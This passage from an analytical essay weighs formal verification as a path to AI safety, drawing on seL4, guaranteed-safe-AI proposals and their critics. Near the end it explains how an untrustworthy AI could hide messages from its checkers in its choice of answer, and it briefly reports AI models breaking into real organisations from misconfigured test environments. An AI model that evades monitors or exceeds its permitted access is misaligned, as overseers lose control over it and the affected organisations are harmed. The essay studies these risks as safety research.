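Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

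Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, drew a similar distinction in a 2014 interview with MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI. He expected verification to be most useful where people can describe the system and its requirements precisely.

Biology is much harder to describe than a lander. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people requires simulating the virus and a human body together. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs starting measurements, and when researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

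Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that a model can be reliable without being precise, as long as the true value of a quantity always lies within the range the model allows. To prove that a machine never overheats, an engineer needs to know that its temperature stays below some limit, but not what the temperature is at each moment.

She suggests treating viruses the same way. A verifier would check each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it could let the virus in. It would model only a tiny patch of cell surface for each pair. If no pair works, the virus can't infect anyone, and nobody has to simulate a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

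This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee requires a full simulation, but it doesn't show that anyone can provide the guarantee. Somebody would have to establish that the model of protein contact never misses a real interaction. The check also covers only infection, and a DNA sequence might code for a poison instead. Ammann acknowledges that the whole scheme is too hard for current methods.

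The two also disagree about how strong a guarantee must be. Dickson thinks only near-certainty is useful against attackers, while Ammann points out that a proof can set a limit on the probability of failure. The value of such a limit depends on how low it is. A proven limit of one in a billion would be worth having, but if a DNA synthesis machine lets through 1% of dangerous orders at random, someone who places 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

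Dickson adds that proofs about DNA machines and drones would be so valuable that some would already exist if they were practical. This argument is weaker, because before 2009 one could have said the same about operating-system kernels, which researchers had been trying to verify since the 1970s. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is also a partial counterexample. In 2015 researchers published proofs that cover how the planes move as well as what the software advises. The proofs assume that pilots follow the advice and that nothing breaks, and the researchers used simulation to study some remaining problems.

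Dickson's objections apply to theorems about an AI system's effects on the world. They have little force against proofs about the software around a model, which he recommends, or about the numbers a network produces.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

*Formal Verification is Overrated* is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs on random inputs. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Like Dickson's, his argument concerns effects on the world. A developer who proves that an AI system is safe in a world model must still convince everyone else that the model matches the world closely enough. In his words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

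Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so people can inspect them. Her answer also relies on the monitoring and backup systems that the 2024 paper recommends.

Moving a problem can help, as it did when the seL4 team proved integrity about the abstract specification instead of the C code. This worked only because the team had already proved that the code refines that specification. No theorem can prove that a world model matches the world. Evidence for that has to come from observation, and an attacker can look for situations that nobody has observed.

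Ammann's reply did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds. He approves of monitoring, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because a guarantee can be valid under stated assumptions while a monitor checks whether those assumptions still hold. The seL4 team valued red teams for much the same reason.

His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the method is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann doesn't recommend the method for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, but she expects it to suit electrical grids and supply chains. ARIA has since dropped its second round of projects on physical systems, so the programme will produce fewer demonstrations that could settle the matter.

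The two sides disagree partly about what the proposals say. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA is safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. He and Tegmark did not mean that the machine would work out which sequences are safe. The critics' reading was reasonable, since the 2023 paper refers to designs that are provably safe for humans. But the version with a list needs only a theorem about conventional software and hardware, so the objection about microbiology doesn't apply to it. Unlike a list of forbidden sequences, a list of approved ones also blocks dangerous sequences that nobody has thought of, though every new design has to wait for the board's approval.

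### Proofs about the network itself

There is less dispute about proving properties of the trained network itself. Hatfield-Dodds calls the parameters of modern models "completely intractable to reason about", even when there are only a few billion. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on such proofs because it checks what the model proposes to do. Omohundro also doubts that current methods will work on large transformers.

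Some advocates of formal methods are blunter. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay from 2025, calls the idea of verifying the learned network "a nonstarter", mainly because of a 2024 study in which Gross and others looked for short proofs about very small transformers. The computation the proofs required still grew almost with the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width would multiply it by nearly eight. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* concedes that the vast majority of machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification", even though Galois sells formal methods and has a commercial interest in saying otherwise.

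These concessions are about large models. They don't affect proofs about small networks, such as the drone controller in the verification competition, and small networks can still be used for important tasks.

### Designing for proof

Omohundro's main reply to the critics is that they imagine verifying existing systems, whereas engineers can design new systems that they can prove safe.

His example is bridges. Engineers have detailed rules for building them, and bridges rarely fall down. If someone wrote the rules in a proof assistant, the proof assistant could check that a new design obeys them, even if an untrusted AI produced it.

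Other participants in the debate objected that the rules assume an honest engineer. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule but has a weakness the rules don't mention. A capable AI could search much more thoroughly than a person. Such an opponent would be deliberately looking for something like the empty-list program. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering rules would not withstand this, and wants people to develop stronger ones.

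The reply about design works well for the software around a model, since engineers can write that software from scratch. It helps with a system's effects on the world only where engineers can restrict it to actions they understand, because they can't redesign human biology to make it easier to reason about.

Hatfield-Dodds has a different doubt about replacing AI with verified software. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so people will keep using it. He also thinks it's easy to turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro would keep the machine learning but make hardware block any action that lacks a proof. Nearly everyone would have to adopt such hardware, and the history of verified software gives little reason to expect that. ExpressOS, for example, blocked most known attacks on phones, but users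 did not adopt it.

### Attackers with the same tools

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a claim about necessity. If a system has no proof of safety, they argue, malicious AI will very likely find its vulnerabilities. Omohundro has supported this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to mean that every safety property a system really has also has a formal proof. The theorem says something narrower. Writing *T* for a set of axioms and *P* for a property:

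> If *P* is true in every possible structure that satisfies *T*, then *P* has a proof from *T*.

A property can be true of a system without following from the axioms written down for it. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and crash if it finds one. It may never crash, yet there may be no proof of this from the usual axioms of mathematics. Programmers seldom write such code, so the gap between truth and proof matters little for ordinary software. It matters more for physical systems, where the axioms must include a description of the world, which may leave out whatever makes the system safe.

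Omohundro's argument about attackers doesn't depend on this theorem. He points out that the abilities that let AI write proofs also make new kinds of cyberattack possible, so people may have to strengthen infrastructure sooner than they expected. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* reports that AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "has increased dramatically over the past few months". Ordinary testing is a poor defence against such attackers because they look for inputs nobody tried.

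This makes proofs more valuable but no easier. People can often write the specification for the software around a model, so the extra need is a good reason to do the proof. In The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The Great Security Update*, HACMS's founding manager Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon explain how formal methods can protect critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI. But harm in general still has no specification, however great the need for a proof.

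Attackers can also work below the level a proof describes. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until neighbouring bits change. A proof about software assumes that this can't happen. Omohundro wants to extend the proofs down to the electrical behaviour of the chip. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* instead recommends treating verified software as one layer of defence among several, because the specification may still not match the world.

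Another weak point is how people configure a system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations from misconfigured test environments. A correct kernel doesn't prevent such misconfiguration, because it enforces whatever permissions people give it.

Dickson also asks how users can know that the machine on their desk, or the chatbot they reach remotely, is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures combined with hardware that detects tampering. A mismatch can occur even when nobody is cheating. In HACMS, the helicopter's original mission computer had a processor that seL4's proofs did not cover.

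### How far the comparison with seL4 and CompCert holds

seL4 and CompCert had several advantages that AI systems may lack.

| Advantage | Software around a model | Trained network | Effects on the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its makers designed it for proof | Possible for new code, rare for existing code | Partly, by training it for robustness or simplifying its layers | Only by restricting what the system may do |
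| People could write the specification | Often | For numerical limits on outputs | For a vehicle's position or a grid's voltage, but not for harm in general |
| They had an exact description to reason about | The program's text | The parameters, if the proof allows for rounding | No, people have to learn how the world behaves from observation |

Designing code for proof made a large difference. Klein told MIRI that verifying code written without proof in mind costs significantly more, and that in 2014 it was unlikely anyone would do so for a kernel like seL4. A team that starts verification late may also find a serious flaw when it can no longer change the design. *Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel*, an early paper by the seL4 team, describes VFiasco, a project to verify an existing kernel written in C++. VFiasco had not succeeded by 2009, when the seL4 team completed the first proof of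 a general-purpose microkernel. Verisoft XT also tried to verify existing code, in Microsoft's Hyper-V, and did not finish.

A trained network resembles these existing kernels more than it resembles seL4, and in one respect it is harder to verify than they are. A verifier could try to recover the reasons Hyper-V's programmers had for each part of the code, but nobody chose a network's parameters one by one, so there may be no such reasons to find.

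The specification is an even larger difference. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, quotes a program-verification researcher who says that "we don't have a formal specification of 'beneficial'", nor any framework able to check one. Even harm to computers alone is difficult to specify. A program might send an ordinary request to someone else's database and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To prove that a program never does such damage, someone would have to describe every system it might contact, including any undiscovered bugs. It is much easier to prove that the program contacts only the servers on a list.

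One point in the advocates' favour is that the record measures human effort. Miyazono (2025) argues in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that AI could soon make up for the shortage of specialists. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, so 20 person-years is a poor guide to how much work a similar kernel proof would take now.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but not that it will help enough with modelling the world. He argues that experts have already put millions of hours into physics and biology, and that AI matching human experts would only add more hours of the same kind. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find mistakes in them, with people reviewing the results. AI may speed up this modelling a great deal, but some of the missing knowledge about biology has to come from experiments on living cells, which take time however fast the AI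 reasons.

A verifier also may not need to deal with the complicated system at all. Klein described to MIRI an arrangement, similar to HACMS's geofence, in which a small, trustworthy controller takes over from a complex one if a vehicle is about to leave safe conditions.

Take a vehicle that never exceeds 10 metres per second and can always brake to a stop within 10 metres. The small controller checks the distance to a wall twice a second. Between checks the vehicle travels at most 5 metres, so the rule is:

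> If the wall is at least 15 metres away, let the complex controller drive. Otherwise, brake.

Whenever the complex controller is allowed to drive, the wall is still at least 10 metres away at the next check, which leaves enough room to stop. The vehicle therefore never hits the wall if it starts at least 15 metres away, whatever the complex controller does. The proof takes a few lines even if that controller is a neural network with a trillion parameters, but it assumes that the brakes work, the sensor measures distance correctly and the wall is the only danger.

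Klein also said that nobody can verify a system with truly unexpected behaviour, "because you just don't know what it will do". The braking example shows a way around this, since the proof covers behaviour that nobody predicted. The approach works there because distance is easy to measure and braking is nearly always safe. For a system that gives medical or political advice, there is no comparable measure of how close it is to doing harm, and refusing to answer can also be harmful.

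Even if an AI system's outputs are checked, an untrustworthy system can hide a message in its choice of answer when many answers satisfy the specification. With 1,024 acceptable answers, it can send 10 bits each time. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But few useful tasks have exactly one correct answer. Many different programs can usually meet the same specification, so this protection would be hard to apply to software. Ammann also suggests a weaker version that only limits how much choice the system has.

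### The attempts that did not finish

seL4 and CompCert are famous partly because their teams completed the proofs. In a talk given while the seL4 proof was under way, Heiser (2008) listed three earlier attempts to verify an operating system. The table adds two later projects.

| Project | Date | What the team completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSOS | 1973–83 | A design in 17 layers and some proofs connecting them, but no proof about the implementation |
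| UCLA Secure Unix | 1980 | 90% of the specifications and 20% of the proofs about the implementation |
| KIT | 1987 | A full proof of a minimal kernel, with on the order of a hundred lines of code |
| Hyper-V (Verisoft XT) | ended 2010 | Proofs about crucial parts of the code |
| seL4 | 2009 | A full proof of the kernel's C code, under stated assumptions |

Only two of the five teams finished a proof of a whole kernel, and one of those kernels was tiny. Neumann (2003), one of the designers of PSOS ("Provably Secure Operating System"), recalls that the team completed the design in 1980 and the project ended three years later.

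Two out of five can't be treated as a success rate either, because Heiser chose his examples to explain why seL4 was worth attempting. Nobody seems to have counted all the attempts. The survey of deployed systems by Huang and colleagues doesn't provide that count, because it included only projects with both a proof and some form of deployment. Ten finished projects would mean a success rate of 83% if 12 teams had tried and 10% if 100 had, but the list of famous successes would be the same in both cases.

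Selection also distorts the figures for effort. The seL4 team spent 20 person-years and succeeded. If four teams each spent that much and only one finished, the effort per finished proof would be 80 person-years. Researchers also choose programs they think they can verify, so even a complete list of attempts would provide little evidence about programs that nobody considered promising.

None of this weakens the claim that such proofs are possible, because one example is enough to show that. The old failures are also poor evidence about what would happen today, because the UCLA and PSOS teams had far slower computers and weaker provers, and some projects may have stopped for lack of money. But a plan for AI safety usually needs more than the possibility of a proof. Nobody can tell from seL4 and CompCert how often teams that begin such a proof complete it, how long they take or what happens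 to the rest, and a government that allowed companies to deploy a system only after someone had proved it safe would want to know all of this.
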